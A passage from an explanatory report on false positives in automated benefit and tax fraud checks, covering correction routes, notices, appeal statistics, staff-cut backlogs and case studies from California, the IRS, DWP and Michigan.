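Allegheny County added an extra step for staff who disagreed with its tool: they needed approval to reject a "mandatory" label. Staff investigated 58% of such high-risk cases before the tool and 71% afterwards. The county introduced the score, the label and the approval rule together, so the rule may account for only part of the rise. A county may reasonably accept more unnecessary visits to avoid missing an abused child. For a benefit office, it makes sense to require the extra step before stopping someone's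 money.

In the invented office, 49% of adverse decisions are wrong, which is a reason to have a second reviewer check each one. This would add 2,990 reviews, an increase of 46%. If the second reviewer were as accurate as the first and made independent mistakes, 441 wrong adverse decisions would remain alongside 1,444 right ones, reducing the share that are wrong to 23%. However, another 76 wrong claims would get through.

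Assuming that the two reviewers err independently probably overstates the benefit of a second review, because the cases that fooled the first reviewer are probably the difficult ones. If the second reviewer cleared only 30% of the remaining false positives, 42% of adverse decisions would still be wrong. Hiding the first decision from the second reviewer and letting them ask for more evidence should both help. The Colorado child protection trial offers some support for group decisions, since the tool reduced disparities between groups of children more when larger teams used it. But the county did not assign team sizes at random, so something else about those teams may explain the difference.

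Caseworkers were found to be unable to tell how accurate their tools are, and they can hardly learn this if they never hear how their cases ended. Feedback from appeals could help them learn it and takes few resources to provide, but none of the studies tested it in a benefit office. In earlier experiments cited by De-Arteaga and colleagues, people relied less on an algorithm after seeing it repeat a mistake. They can end up relying on it too little, so the feedback should identify the type of case that went wrong. Telling Nasreen that tribunals keep finding disregarded compensation in savings cases would help her more than a monthly count of lost appeals.

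Appeals also make reviewers look much more accurate than they are. Suppose people appeal 10% of the 1,470 wrong adverse decisions and win every time. The reviewers will hear about 147 mistakes in 2,990 decisions. If they assume the rest were correct, they will estimate their error rate at 5%, when it is 49%.

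## How a wrongly flagged person gets the decision changed

An appeal to an independent tribunal is often the most thorough way to correct a wrong decision, but it is too slow for someone whose rent is due. According to *Tribunal Statistics Quarterly* (2026), social security cases that British tribunals closed between April and June 2026 had taken an average of 37 weeks. Some disputes don't need an appeal, because a caseworker with the right file could settle them in a five-minute phone call.

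### The correction routes

A claimant like Carol has several possible ways to get the decision changed, listed roughly from the cheapest and fastest to the slowest. How long each takes depends heavily on how many staff the body handling it has.

| Route | Who must act | What has to be shown | Time | Payment meanwhile |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Automatic reinstatement | The body | Its own records support the claim | As long as the check takes | Restarts when the check clears the claim |
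| Phone call | The claimant | Enough to satisfy the official | Minutes, if someone answers | Can restart the same day |
| Sending evidence | The claimant, then a caseworker | Documents that answer the body's question | Days or weeks | Continues unless the body has suspended it |
| Reconsideration | The claimant, then the same body | The decision was wrong | Weeks or months | Usually stays stopped |
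| Appeal | The claimant, then a judge | The decision was wrong | Months | Usually stays stopped |
| Complaint, ombudsman or court | The claimant, often with an adviser | The body behaved badly or unlawfully | Months or years | Usually stays stopped unless a court intervenes |

Only automatic reinstatement helps someone who never opened the letter, but it depends on the public body already having the right evidence. HMRC restored some Child Benefit payments automatically, according to the National Audit Office's *HMRC must apply lessons from innovative attempts to reduce Child Benefit fraud*.

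A phone call can be almost as quick, but only if the person who answers can see the file and has the authority to restart payment.

Reconsideration is cheaper than an appeal but less independent. The Department for Work and Pensions (DWP) regularly reviews existing awards of Personal Independence Payment, a disability benefit. According to its *Personal Independence Payment official statistics to January 2026*, claimants appealed after 36% of completed reconsiderations of those reviews. In 47% of these appeals, DWP changed its decision in the claimant's favour before the tribunal heard the case, although it had already considered each decision twice. Some claimants may have sent new evidence with their appeal, but others probably waited months for a result that the reconsideration should have given them.

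Claimants whose cases reach a hearing often win. Tribunals found for the claimant in 60% of the social security cases they heard between April and June 2026, and in 45% of those about Universal Credit. They had 129,000 cases open at the end of June, about a year's work at the current rate.

A complaint is mainly about how the public body behaved, and it can end in an apology or compensation without changing the award. The Department for Work and Pensions upheld or partly upheld about four in ten of the complaints it closed in the last quarter of 2025 (*DWP Complaints Statistics to December 2025*, 2026). An ombudsman can investigate complaints that the body has failed to resolve. Courts are the slowest route for most individuals, but a lawsuit can change a practice for everyone it affects.

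### Who has to prove what

When there is little evidence, the outcome depends on who has to find more. Suspending payment leaves most of that work to the claimant, whatever the law says about the burden of proof. According to The Detail, HMRC defended immediate suspension in an internal report, partly by saying that it had the effect of "prompting customers to contact us to confirm their eligibility". It probably did prompt many of them, but parents who couldn't find the documents lost their payments just as parents who had moved abroad did.

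There is a reasonable case for asking the claimant, because Carol knows where her £17,500 came from and DWP would have to search to find out. But she may not know that its origin matters. Some claimants also have to prove that something never happened, such as a flight they didn't board.

Under a fair division of the work, the public body would confirm the fact that raised the concern and explain why it matters. The claimant would then supply any information that only she is likely to have, and staff would accept any reasonable evidence of it. If Carol has lost the letter about her compensation, a bank statement naming the payer should be enough. The body should carry the full burden of proof when it wants to create a debt or impose a penalty, because it is then trying to take money from the claimant and may be accusing her of dishonesty.

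### California's suspended claims

During the pandemic, criminals used stolen identities to claim unemployment benefits across the United States, mostly through a temporary federal programme with few safeguards. In December 2020 California's Employment Development Department (EDD) hired a consultant to check nearly 10 million claims for signs of fraud. The consultant flagged 1.1 million, and EDD stopped payments on those claims without warning. To restart payments, claimants had to prove their identity through a new verification service.

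EDD eventually confirmed 600,000 of the flagged claims, or 55%, as legitimate, according to *Improving California's Unemployment Insurance Program* (2022), a report by the state legislature's nonpartisan Legislative Analyst's Office. The process left those people without benefits for several weeks. At the state programme's average of about $330 a week, a three-week delay would have held up nearly $1,000 per person.

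The check's precision was therefore at most 45%, and that high only if everyone else was ineligible. The Pacific Coast Business Times' *State says it's still getting a handle on unemployment fraud* reports that, as of mid-February 2021, about 409,000 people had verified their identities and about 454,000 had never opened the email telling them to do so. EDD classed only 67,000 claims as known or suspected fraud. If it had rejected everyone who had not yet verified, it would have wrongly rejected roughly 190,000 people whose claims it later confirmed.

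The Legislative Analyst's Office argues that EDD should have given claimants 30 days to prove their identity before it stopped paying. With so much identity theft, four more weeks of benefits would have cost about $90 million for the 67,000 claims that EDD suspected in February, or up to $660 million if all 500,000 unconfirmed claims were fraudulent and still being paid. Those costs are a good reason not to allow a full month, but they don't rule out a week or two.

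EDD also disqualified 3.4 million claims, about one in four during the pandemic, for failing to respond to its requests for information. Nearly all of these disqualifications were over identity documents that claimants had not sent or EDD had not processed. Each EDD field office had an estimated 450 pounds of unopened mail at the time, so EDD had presumably received some of the missing documents. Fewer than 1% of callers reached staff. About 200,000 people appealed, and the appeals board overturned EDD's action in 78% of their cases.

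The legislature did not learn about most of these disqualifications from EDD's regular reports. It had ordered EDD to report how many workers it found ineligible, and EDD reported 705,000 denials and disqualifications up to June 2021. EDD left out people who had broken only a procedural rule because it had decided that they were not "found ineligible". But when it estimated fraud in the state programme, it treated claimants as fraudulent if they had not confirmed their identity, so people who didn't reply could add to the fraud estimate without appearing in the count of denials. EDD's estimate was $1.3 billion, while the Legislative Analyst's Office thinks the true figure may have been as low as $100 million.

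EDD has since changed how it treats people who are already receiving benefits. The California Employment Development Department's *Notice of Class Action Settlement* describes an agreement with the Center for Workers' Rights, which had sued over payments being stopped indefinitely. EDD denied breaking the law. Under the agreement, EDD must keep paying while it investigates a question about past weeks. If the question concerns current or future weeks, EDD has until the end of the following week to decide. If it misses that deadline, it must usually make conditional payments. If EDD later finds the person ineligible, they owe that money back, although they can ask EDD to waive the debt. Conditional payment is much better than none, but a cautious claimant might be afraid to spend money they may have to repay.

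Despite these changes, there was another large freeze in December 2021. LAist reported that EDD froze 345,000 disability insurance claims over suspected fraud and that many calls about them went unanswered.

The California State Auditor's *State High-Risk Audit Program* (2025) reports that the appeals board changed the California Employment Development Department's (EDD's) decision in the claimant's favour on more than 43% of the issues appealed in 2023 and 2024. As of March 2025, the board was resolving fewer than 4% of first appeals within 30 days, and the federal standard is at least 60%. EDD's *2025 Year in Review* claims historically high levels of service and speed for unemployment claimants. Both reports could be accurate, since EDD can answer the phone faster without making better decisions.

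### What a usable notice contains

A claimant can't correct a mistake without knowing what it is. Daniela Urban of the Center for Workers' Rights told KQED that people whose payments had stopped were stuck because EDD had not told them what, if anything, they needed to provide.

A usable notice gives the data that the body relied on, the reason they matter, the evidence that would settle the question, the deadline, and a way to reach someone who can correct the mistake. Carol's might read:

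> Your bank has told us that your accounts have held more than £16,000 since 3 April. People with this much in savings can't normally get Universal Credit, but we ignore some kinds of money, including certain compensation payments. If some of your savings came from compensation, please send us the award letter or a bank statement that names the payer. If you have neither, tell us who paid you and we will ask them. Please reply by 14 June. We will keep paying you until then. Anyone who answers when you call the number below can see your case and close this enquiry.

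The sentence about compensation is the most likely to prevent an error. If a standard letter asked Carol to "provide details of your capital", she could send an accurate statement that shows £21,000 but not where it came from.

A lawsuit against California's Employment Development Department (EDD) alleged that some benefit claimants learned of a decision only after the state had taken money from their wages or tax refunds. According to Rosen Bien Galvan & Grunfeld's *Settlement Ensures Future Claimants Will Get Fair Warning Before Facing Benefit Denials* (2025), an account by the claimants' lawyers, EDD sent its decisions only by post and wrote them at a college reading level. Under the settlement, which still needed court approval in March 2025, EDD agreed to use email and text messages as well, check addresses against other records, give fuller reasons and tell people that it might waive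 a debt. It also agreed to rewrite its notices at an eighth-grade level, suitable for a reader of about 13.

Adding email is sensible, but the 454,000 unopened messages are a reason to keep sending letters too. An unexpected email asking for identity documents also looks a lot like a scam. The Legislative Analyst's Office suggests minimum standards for how long people have to reply and how many times EDD must try to call, text or email before it cuts a claim. In another settlement, described in the Legal Aid Foundation of Los Angeles' *Language Rights Advocates Reach Agreement with CA EDD*, EDD agreed to offer its unemployment services in all the languages Californians use.

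An office can test a notice before sending thousands of copies. It could show the draft to 20 claimants and ask each what they would send back. If several don't know, rewriting the notice will prevent a lot of phone calls.

### Keeping the selection criteria secret

DWP keeps some of its criteria for Targeted Case Reviews confidential, with good reason. If a benefit office announced that it looked closely at applications from email accounts less than a month old, fraudsters would open their accounts earlier. Most eligible applicants with new accounts wouldn't, so the check would catch fewer frauds but still flag almost as many eligible people.

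This reason applies to how an office chooses cases, but it is much weaker for the facts behind an adverse decision, because a claimant can't answer an allegation she hasn't seen. DWP would give away nothing by telling Carol about the bank's report, since the £16,000 limit is public and she knows her own balance. If a risk score flagged her, staff could keep its inputs secret and still tell her which facts they needed to establish. They would then have to base their decision on evidence about those facts and give the score no weight.

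Secrecy can also keep a bad rule in place, because claimants can't point out that a criterion ignores a common exception if they don't know it exists. An auditor or regulator should therefore see all the criteria and how often each one flags someone wrongly. Staff might need to delay telling someone about an investigation if they have grounds to think that person would destroy evidence, but such cases don't justify vague letters to everyone else.

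### Why appeals undercount errors

A benefit office that counts its errors only by successful appeals will miss most of them. If it wrongly terminates 1,000 people's awards, and 150 of them appeal and 100 win, it counts 100 errors and misses 900.

An office that knows this might apply the success rate of appeals to all its terminations, but it could then overestimate its errors. Suppose it also terminated 2,000 awards correctly, and 50 of those people appealed and lost. Half of the 200 appeals succeeded, so the office would estimate 1,500 errors in 3,000 terminations, when the true number is 1,000. People with a strong case are more likely to appeal, so the success rate is too high to apply to those who didn't.

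American figures suggest that appealed denials of unemployment benefits are wrong more often than denials in general, although the figures cover different periods. *Workers Denied* (2025), a report by the National Employment Law Project, a workers' advocacy group, says that between 9% and 19% of all denials over the past ten years were improper. From 2019 to 2021, workers outside California who appealed won slightly less than a quarter of the time.

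Published overturn rates can differ widely and still all be correct. In Personal Independence Payment, tribunals found for the claimant in 67% of recent hearings, but they overturned 1% of all DWP's decisions on award reviews after assessments between October 2020 and September 2025. The 67% excludes people whose cases never reached a hearing, and the 1% is calculated as if every unchallenged decision had been upheld. Neither figure includes appeals that DWP conceded before a hearing. The tribunal figures are also broken down by benefit rather than by what prompted the decision, so they can't show how often automated detections are wrong.

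The share of people who appeal can change too. ABC7 News reported that about 250,000 California workers a year appealed benefit denials between 2014 and 2019, and that up to 300,000 more did not. If both figures are annual, at least 45% of denied workers appealed. During the pandemic, California's Employment Development Department (EDD) disqualified 3.4 million people for not replying, and only about 6% of them appealed. Counting only successful appeals would give about 156,000 wrong disqualifications, while applying the 78% success rate to all 3.4 million would give about 2.7 million. The Legislative Analyst's Office estimates that EDD improperly denied benefits of any kind to around one million workers during the pandemic.

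Losing an appeal doesn't prove that the original decision was right. The California State Auditor found in 2014 that attending the hearing seemed to have a significant effect on the outcome, so some eligible people may have lost because they couldn't be there. According to a British government answer reproduced on the parliamentary records website Parallel Parliament, claimants may bring new evidence or give oral testimony at the hearing, so a successful appeal doesn't always mean that the caseworker was careless. The claimant has still gone without money to which the tribunal found them entitled.

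To estimate its errors properly, an office has to recheck a random sample of the decisions nobody appealed. In the invented example, 850 of the 2,800 unappealed terminations were wrong, so a thorough recheck of 300 would find about 91 errors. Scaling that result up to all 2,800 and adding the 100 successful appeals would give an estimate of roughly 800 to 1,100 wrong terminations. California's Legislative Analyst's Office recommends a similar review, in which appeal judges would help the State Auditor check a random sample of denials.

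If someone in the sample lost an award for not replying, staff should try to reach them another way, perhaps by phone or through an advice charity. The office should also record "closed, no reply" separately from "found ineligible", and allow a late reply to change the result.

### Correcting every record

After someone wins an appeal, the effects of the original decision may still need to be reversed. Suppose a tribunal restores Carol's award. DWP has to pay the arrears, cancel the debt, refund anything it has already recovered and remove any penalty. If it told the council that her savings were too high, it also has to tell the council that this was wrong. Each office needs a record of where it sent the original decision, because it can't correct copies it doesn't know about.

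In 2020, California's Employment Development Department (EDD) told Bank of America to freeze 344,000 accounts that claimants used to receive their benefits. The California State Auditor found that EDD had no plan to help the legitimate claimants whose accounts were frozen. Finding these claimants eligible did little to help them until somebody also told the bank.

The detection system needs correcting as well. If DWP restores Carol's award but does not record the disregard, her bank may report the same savings again and she will get another letter. The record should include an end date if the disregard is temporary. If a model learns from past cases, staff also have to change the outcome stored for her case.

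The settlement over stopped payments also covered late repayment demands, and its terms for these are a good example of a complete correction. EDD had demanded repayment from people more than a year after their benefit year ended, without finding that they had been dishonest. It agreed to cancel those demands, refund what people had paid (minus certain other benefit debts), retrain its staff and program its new computer system to prevent late notices.

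Individual appeals rarely change the practices of California's Employment Development Department (EDD). EDD has to follow precedents set by the full appeals board, but it does not usually challenge a judge's ruling against it, so those cases never reach the full board. EDD could lose thousands of appeals over the same procedure without having to change it. The State Auditor found in 2014 that neither EDD nor the board tracked why so many decisions were overturned. The Legislative Analyst's Office wants the board to have the power to change EDD's practices directly.

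An agency can often find the cause of wrong flags more easily by looking at why its staff keep clearing the same kind of case. EDD noticed that many applicants wrote their date of birth with the day before the month, as people do in much of the world, and that this sent their claims to manual review. It changed the online form, and the mistakes and resulting delays became less common.

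## What happens to flagged cases when staff are cut

Most ways of correcting a mistake need a caseworker who is free to read a letter or answer the phone. If a public body cuts staff but doesn't change its computer checks, the checks keep flagging cases at the same rate and more cases wait for review. The harm depends on the size of the staff shortfall and on whether people get their money while they wait.

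### How a backlog grows

Suppose an office's checks produce 5,000 detections a week, and its 100 caseworkers each close 50 cases a week, so it just keeps up. If it loses a quarter of its caseworkers, the remaining 75 close 3,750 cases a week and the backlog grows by 1,250 a week. After six months the backlog contains 32,500 cases, and a new case waits almost nine weeks. If 60% of the detections are false positives, 19,500 of the people in the backlog are waiting because a check flagged them by mistake.

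Bringing back the 25 caseworkers would cut the wait to six and a half weeks, but the backlog would stay at 32,500 cases, because 100 caseworkers can close only as many as arrive. To clear the backlog over the following six months, the office would need 125 caseworkers, and the extra pay would cancel out what it had saved during the cut. So a temporary cut only postpones the spending, unless the office leaves some cases unreviewed.

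This calculation is too optimistic if the caseworkers also answer the phone. A caseworker who closes 50 cases in a 35-hour week spends 42 minutes on each, so four ten-minute calls take about as long as one case. In HMRC's Child Benefit enquiries, weekly calls ranged from 2% to 19% of open enquiries. If the invented office's weekly calls equal 10% of its backlog, the backlog reaches about 45,000 after six months instead of 32,500. By then the caseworkers are closing about 2,600 cases a week, and the wait is about 17 weeks.

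The office could keep more time for casework by answering fewer calls, but some calls save time. If a claimant can settle the matter in a ten-minute call, the caseworker avoids a 42-minute review. The calls worth preventing are from people who only want to know whether anyone has read their letter. The office can prevent many of these by telling people when to expect a decision.

A manager can also hide the shortage by asking each remaining caseworker to close 67 cases a week. No backlog appears, but each case gets 31 minutes instead of 42. HMRC made a similar trade-off when it moved its payroll check to suit temporary staff.

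### Who bears the shortage

Every office has a default for cases that nobody has reviewed, even if no manager ever chose one. The office can hold the payment, release it, or let the computer act on the detection. Suppose that each person in the invented backlog is due £100 a week, and ignore the phone calls. After six months, the three defaults would have these results:

| Default | Eligible people | Public money | Reported backlog |
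|---|---|---|---|
| Hold the payment | 19,500 go without a total of £1.95 million a week | No loss while the cases wait | 32,500 |
| Release the payment | All get their money | £1.3 million a week goes to ineligible people | 32,500 |
| Act on the detection | 19,500 have lost their awards | No loss unless people appeal | None |

Acting on the detection is the worst of these for claimants and the hardest to notice. A manager who watched only the backlog would think the office was coping well, even though it was wrongly ending the awards of 750 eligible people every week. The American rule on matched data would usually forbid this, and in Britain such decisions would probably count as solely automated.

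Releasing a flagged payment before review can still leave the claimant bearing the cost of the staff shortage. If the office demands the money back after a late review, the claimant is left with a debt. The public body bears the cost only if it gives up its claim to the money.

The cost of releasing a payment by mistake also depends on the kind of payment. With a weekly benefit, the office can stop the next payment, so the mistake costs little if staff find it soon. A tax refund usually goes out all at once, and if it goes to a thief, the tax authority may never get it back.

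### The IRS's identity-theft filters

The US Internal Revenue Service (IRS) generally holds a refund if it suspects that a thief has filed the tax return in someone else's name. It had 76 filters to detect such returns in the 2025 filing season, according to *The IRS Continues to Improve the Detection and Prevention of Individual Identity Theft* (2026), an audit by the Treasury Inspector General for Tax Administration (TIGTA). The IRS first tries to confirm from its own data that a flagged return is genuine. If it can't, it writes to the taxpayer, who has to prove their identity before the IRS will release the refund.

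The filters flagged more than 2.1 million returns by mid-April 2025, according to the *Fiscal Year 2026 Objectives Report to Congress* from the Taxpayer Advocate Service, an independent watchdog inside the IRS. The service's *Objectives Report to Congress Fiscal Year 2027* (2026) gave totals of 2.3 million for the 2025 season and 2.6 million for the 2026 season. TIGTA counted 3.0 million for 2025 through late November.

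The share of flagged returns that were genuine averaged 59% from 2018 to 2022, then fell to 55% in 2023 and 52% in 2024. Bloomberg Law's *IRS Prevents Loss of $7 Billion With Identity Theft Detection* (2026) reports an IRS statement that the agency had reduced this rate by 52%. TIGTA's figures show a drop of only three percentage points from 2023 to 2024, so someone seems to have mistaken the new rate for the size of the reduction.

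Even 52% may be too low. The filters selected 7.5 million returns in 2024 and 2025, but the IRS had confirmed only 329,000 (about 4%) as identity theft. It had neither cleared nor confirmed a large group of the others. Many of these probably came from thieves, who have good reason not to reply, but a genuine taxpayer who lost the letter or gave up on the phone would look the same. If a staff shortage makes more people give up, the filters could appear more accurate.

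TIGTA also reports that in 2024 the IRS widened some filters to include a type of return they had previously left out, though the published audit conceals which type. Selections of these returns rose from 78,000 to 263,000, and the share that were genuine rose from 22% to 50%. The change therefore added about 114,000 genuine returns and 71,000 suspect ones, so roughly 62% of the extra selections were genuine. The IRS may still have been right to make the change, given how much a fraudulent refund can cost. But a body that has to flag fewer cases should look at the precision of its latest additions, which can be much lower than its average.

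### The 2026 season with fewer staff

The IRS had about 102,000 employees before the 2025 tax season and 74,000 at the start of the 2026 season, a 27% drop. The division that processes returns and answers taxpayers' calls expected to lose about 22% of its staff. ABC News' *IRS did better than expected in tax season after slashing staff* reports that employees working on the 2025 season could not take a buyout until after the filing deadline. The two seasons therefore give a rough comparison of the service before and after the cuts.

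In the 2026 season, the phone line for people with flagged returns received 2.4 million calls. Staff answered 459,000 of them, or 19%, after an average wait of 20 minutes. The line's "level of service", which leaves out callers who never get past the opening prompts, fell from 29% in 2025 to 21% in 2026.

The IRS had also lowered its target for answering calls that year, from 85% to 70%, so that staff could spend more time on paperwork. This was reasonable, because an office that wants to answer nearly every call at busy times needs staff who sit idle at quiet ones. In the 2023 season, IRS phone staff spent nearly 1.3 million hours waiting for calls. The Taxpayer Advocate Service estimates that they could have closed more than 1.5 million cases in that time. But the target did not cover the line for flagged returns, according to the Service's *National Taxpayer Advocate issues mid-year report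 to Congress* (2026), so it doesn't directly explain the poor service there.

Given how few calls the IRS answered, one would expect many more flagged returns to be waiting at the end of the season. That isn't what happened:

| | 2025 season | 2026 season |
|---|---|---|
| Flagged returns | 2.3 million | 2.6 million |
| Released after the taxpayer proved their identity | 737,000 | 887,000 |
| Released without contacting the taxpayer | 24,000 | 269,000 |
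| Confirmed as identity theft | 68,000 | 59,000 |
| Neither released nor confirmed by mid-April | About 1.5 million | About 1.4 million |

The IRS flagged more returns with fewer staff, yet it left slightly fewer unresolved. It released 395,000 more returns than the year before, and releases without contacting the taxpayer accounted for 245,000 of that increase. Some of the 245,000 may reflect timing or definitions, since TIGTA counts 955,000 such releases over 2024 and most of 2025, far more than the 24,000 in the table would suggest.

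Online verification also helped. Even if every answered call led to a release, at least 428,000 of the 887,000 taxpayers who proved their identity must have done so in some way other than by phone. IRS managers told TIGTA that most people use the website.

The loss of staff probably did the most harm to people who couldn't go online. Some IRS letters allow a taxpayer to prove their identity only by phone, and a few only in person. If every call had the same 19% chance of success, someone with a phone-only letter would need about five calls on average to get through. The number of fully staffed walk-in centres fell from 102 to 42. TIGTA found that in 2023 and 2024 the IRS processed returns within 13 days on average after people proved their identity, but TIGTA did not examine how long people took to prove it.

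The IRS has other filters for refund fraud that does not involve a stolen identity, such as invented wages. It generally checks the selected returns against employers' records itself. The filters selected 218,000 returns by mid-April 2026, down from 250,000 a year earlier, but the number cleared for release fell much further, from 104,000 to 62,000. A shortage of reviewers could explain this larger fall, but so could better filters, which would select fewer genuine returns. The Taxpayer Advocate Service does not identify the cause.

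### The separate queue for victims of identity theft

Press reports of IRS delays of nearly two years concern people in whose name a thief has actually filed, not people whose returns only resembled a thief's. The IRS has to work out which return is genuine before it can pay the victim's refund.

The IRS took an average of 600 days to close these victims' cases in the 2026 fiscal year up to April. The average has fallen from 676 days in 2024 and 630 in 2025, so the long delays began before the staff cuts. The Taxpayer Advocate Service does not know whether the main cause is too few staff or inefficient procedures. The unit had the equivalent of 1,321 full-time employees in February 2026, but they spent 15% of their hours answering phones during the filing season, which took the equivalent of about 200 employees away from casework.

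The improvement in the average may also be misleading, because the average includes only closed cases. The number of victims waiting rose from about 387,000 at the end of the 2025 season to more than 500,000 a year later. If staff close more of the newer cases, the average falls even though people with the oldest cases are still waiting.

The harm to these victims is the strongest reason to hold a suspicious refund. IRS officials told TIGTA that having to prove one's identity is less of a burden than dealing with a fraudulent return that the filters missed. If the IRS releases a refund to a thief, the real taxpayer may wait 20 months for their own. Holding and releasing suspicious refunds can both harm innocent people, so paying everyone on time would help some of them and hurt others.

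### Carer's Allowance and the unopened alerts

In Britain, DWP had the opposite default for Carer's Allowance and kept paying carers whose earnings had triggered an alert that nobody had examined. In 2024-25, the benefit was worth £81.90 a week to people who cared for someone for at least 35 hours a week and earned no more than £151 a week after tax and certain expenses.

DWP investigated 50,000 earnings alerts in 2022-23, 47% of those available, according to the National Audit Office's *Carer's Allowance* (2024). A quarter of the investigations found or prevented an overpayment. If the same share of the other 56,000 or so alerts were right, DWP missed about 14,000 cases. The true number is probably lower, because DWP used an algorithm to choose the alerts it thought most "fruitful", as the government-commissioned *Independent Review of Carer's Allowance Overpayments* (Sayce, 2025) describes.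 The review also found that DWP examined only about half of the alerts from 2019 to 2024.

The default worked well for most carers. If the unexamined alerts were no more accurate than the others, at least three-quarters of them concerned people who were not being overpaid, and those people kept their money without having to prove anything. The default harmed carers who were over the limit and didn't know it.

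A carer who earns even a penny over the weekly limit loses that week's whole allowance. Suppose a carer earned £1 over the limit every week in 2023-24, when the allowance was £76.75 a week. If DWP had opened the alert after four weeks, she would have owed £307. If it had waited a year, she would have owed £3,991 for earning an extra £52. DWP might also have fined her £50 for failing to report her earnings, even though it already had an alert about them. It imposed 30,129 of these penalties on Carer's Allowance claimants in 2023-24, about 50% more than five years earlier. Sayce thought the penalties were inappropriate where DWP's rules and letters had been unclear.

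Total Carer's Allowance debt rose from £150.2 million in 2018-19 to £251.7 million in 2023-24. DWP can record a debt only after it has found the overpayment, so the total excludes debts behind alerts it never opened. The total also includes debts with other causes, such as people having stopped providing care, so the increase does not measure the cost of the unopened alerts. High earnings accounted for about 58% of the overpayments DWP detected in 2023-24.

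The increase came almost entirely from the number of people in debt, which rose by 71% to 136,730. The average debt stayed at around £1,850. The average new overpayment fell from £1,471 in 2019-20 to £988 in 2023-24, which suggests that DWP was finding overpayments sooner. But 339 of the overpayments it found in 2023-24 were more than £10,000.

Some of the debt may not be a real loss to the government. Many carers also receive Universal Credit, which DWP reduces by the amount of their Carer's Allowance. A carer who wrongly received the allowance has therefore often received too little Universal Credit. DWP leaves it to the carer to get this corrected, so she may repay the allowance without receiving the Universal Credit she is owed.

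### How far staffing explains the alerts

During the pandemic, DWP moved staff from Carer's Allowance to other work, such as new Universal Credit claims. The number of staff administering the allowance fell from 627 in 2019-20 to 514 in 2020-21. In the same year, the number of new overpayments DWP identified fell by almost half, from 60,739 to 32,507, then rose to 60,114 the next year. DWP probably found fewer overpayments partly because fewer staff were looking for them, though some carers may also have earned less during the pandemic.

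The staff shortage does not fully explain why DWP left so many alerts unopened. In 2022-23 it had 706 staff on Carer's Allowance, the most in the six years that the National Audit Office examined, but it still investigated only 47% of the alerts. Staff in a separate directorate investigate overpayments, and DWP doesn't record how much of their time goes on the allowance. It therefore has no reliable figure for the cost of its existing reviews, which makes it hard to estimate the cost of opening the rest.

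In 2023-24 the number of staff administering the allowance fell to 553. Each had about 1,630 paid claimants to look after, compared with 1,260 five years earlier.

More staff would have prevented some large debts but also created some wrong ones. Sayce found that DWP's 2020 guidance on averaging irregular earnings was inconsistent with the regulations. Caseworkers who followed it could treat a carer as over the earnings limit because of one week of high earnings, when a lawful average might have kept her under it. Opening every alert under that guidance would have spread the mistake to more people and left more decisions for a mass review to correct.

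### The choices for a manager who loses staff

A manager often can't prevent a staff cut but may be able to change how many cases the computer flags and what happens to the ones nobody reviews. The simplest response is to flag fewer cases. In the invented office, the backlog stops growing if detections fall from 5,000 to 3,750 a week. If the manager drops the 1,250 weakest detections, and only 15% of those are right, the office misses about 190 of the 2,000 wrong claims it used to flag each week but spares more than 1,060 eligible people a review. The share of detections that are right rises from 40% to 48%.

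To do this, the office has to know which detections are weak. With a fixed rule, it might ignore small amounts over the limit. That would work badly for Carer's Allowance, where earning £1 too much creates the same debt as earning £100 too much. If an office decides a case isn't worth flagging today, it should not ask for all the money three years later.

The manager could instead keep every detection and change the order in which staff review them. DWP's algorithm prioritised the alerts likely to uncover the most overpayment. Under that approach, a carer who was over the limit for a year but has since left her job might owe £4,000 and be reviewed before a carer who went over the limit last week and is still working. But the first carer's debt won't grow while she waits, whereas the second's grows by a full week's allowance every week. Reviewing the second carer first does more to prevent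 harm and may also save more public money.

Where the office holds payments, a ranking by harm would start with people who have gone longest without money or have the least to live on. The office would have to ask about hardship, because a claimant's file may not show that she is about to lose her home. Ranking would not reduce the shortfall, though. If 1,250 more cases arrive each week than staff can close, people at the bottom of the ranking may wait forever.

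A deadline would protect eligible claimants whose payments are held. The office could promise to pay the claimant and close the case if nobody has reviewed a held payment within four weeks. In the invented office, about 1,250 cases a week would eventually reach the deadline, and roughly 750 of them would belong to eligible people. The other 500 would cost the office £100 a week each until the error was caught some other way. That loss would fall on the public body, which has at least some control over how many caseworkers it employs and would have a reason to hire more if the loss were too large.

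A deadline is much riskier in identity theft cases, since a thief would only have to wait for it to pass. The IRS could instead use a deadline to make staff act, such as by trying to call a taxpayer who hasn't replied within a month. According to the Taxpayer Advocate Service, the IRS currently makes no further attempt to reach people after its first letter.

The office can also automate some clearances while leaving every adverse decision to a person. The IRS does something similar when it releases returns based on its own records. HMRC eventually cleared 22% of its Child Benefit matches using payroll records, although staff did the checking. If the invented office could clear the same share automatically, its caseworkers would have 3,900 cases a week to review instead of 5,000, close to the 3,750 they can manage.

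In practice, the gain would be smaller, because a computer can usually clear only the easy cases. If those would have taken a caseworker 15 minutes each, the remaining cases would take an average of 50 minutes instead of 42, and caseworkers could close only about 3,170 a week. Clearing the easy cases by computer would slow the backlog's growth from 1,250 cases a week to about 725, but not stop it. The people left in the backlog would tend to be those with few official records, such as the self-employed.

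Automatic clearance will let some wrong claims through. Each week, the IRS releases some flagged returns because they have a low probability of identity theft, without confirming who filed them. It released almost 634,000 this way from 2023 to 2025. An agency that does this should have staff check a random sample of the cleared cases, or it won't know how many it cleared wrongly. It can usually accept more mistakes here than in adverse decisions, because a wrongly cleared claimant isn't left without money for food, but in identity theft cases a wrong clearance may harm the person whose identity was stolen.

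The last option is to stop the programme, permanently or temporarily. Stopping permanently makes sense if the check does more harm than its savings justify, but that is unlikely to be true of the IRS's filters, which the agency credits with protecting $7 billion in two years. A pause is easier to defend. If the invented office stopped flagging new cases after six months, its 75 caseworkers could clear the backlog in less than nine weeks. About 17,000 wrong claims would go unflagged during that time, but where payments are regular, the office could still find most of them afterwards. Once it restarted, it would have to limit detections to 3,750 a week to keep the backlog from growing again.

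## Correcting a whole programme of wrong detections

Between October 2013 and August 2015, Michigan's unemployment agency used a computer system called MiDAS to accuse tens of thousands of people of benefit fraud. People appealed only about 7% of the cases. Staff later re-examined the 62,784 cases without an appeal and reversed about 44,000 of the fraud findings, or 70%, according to the Michigan Unemployment Insurance Agency's *Michigan's unemployment agency completes review of fraud determination cases* (2017). These 44,000 findings would have stood if the agency had relied on appeals to correct them.

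Case-by-case correction suits an isolated mistake, such as a caseworker misreading Carol's compensation letter. It works badly when the rule is wrong, because each person has to discover the same fault and staff have to correct each case from scratch. A mass review puts that work on the public body, which already knows what went wrong and whom it affected.

### The steps of a mass review

Suppose DWP discovered that its software had never applied the disregard for compensation, so that Carol and several thousand others had wrongly lost their awards. A full correction would take seven steps:

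1. Stop making decisions under the faulty rule, or the number of people to repay will keep growing.
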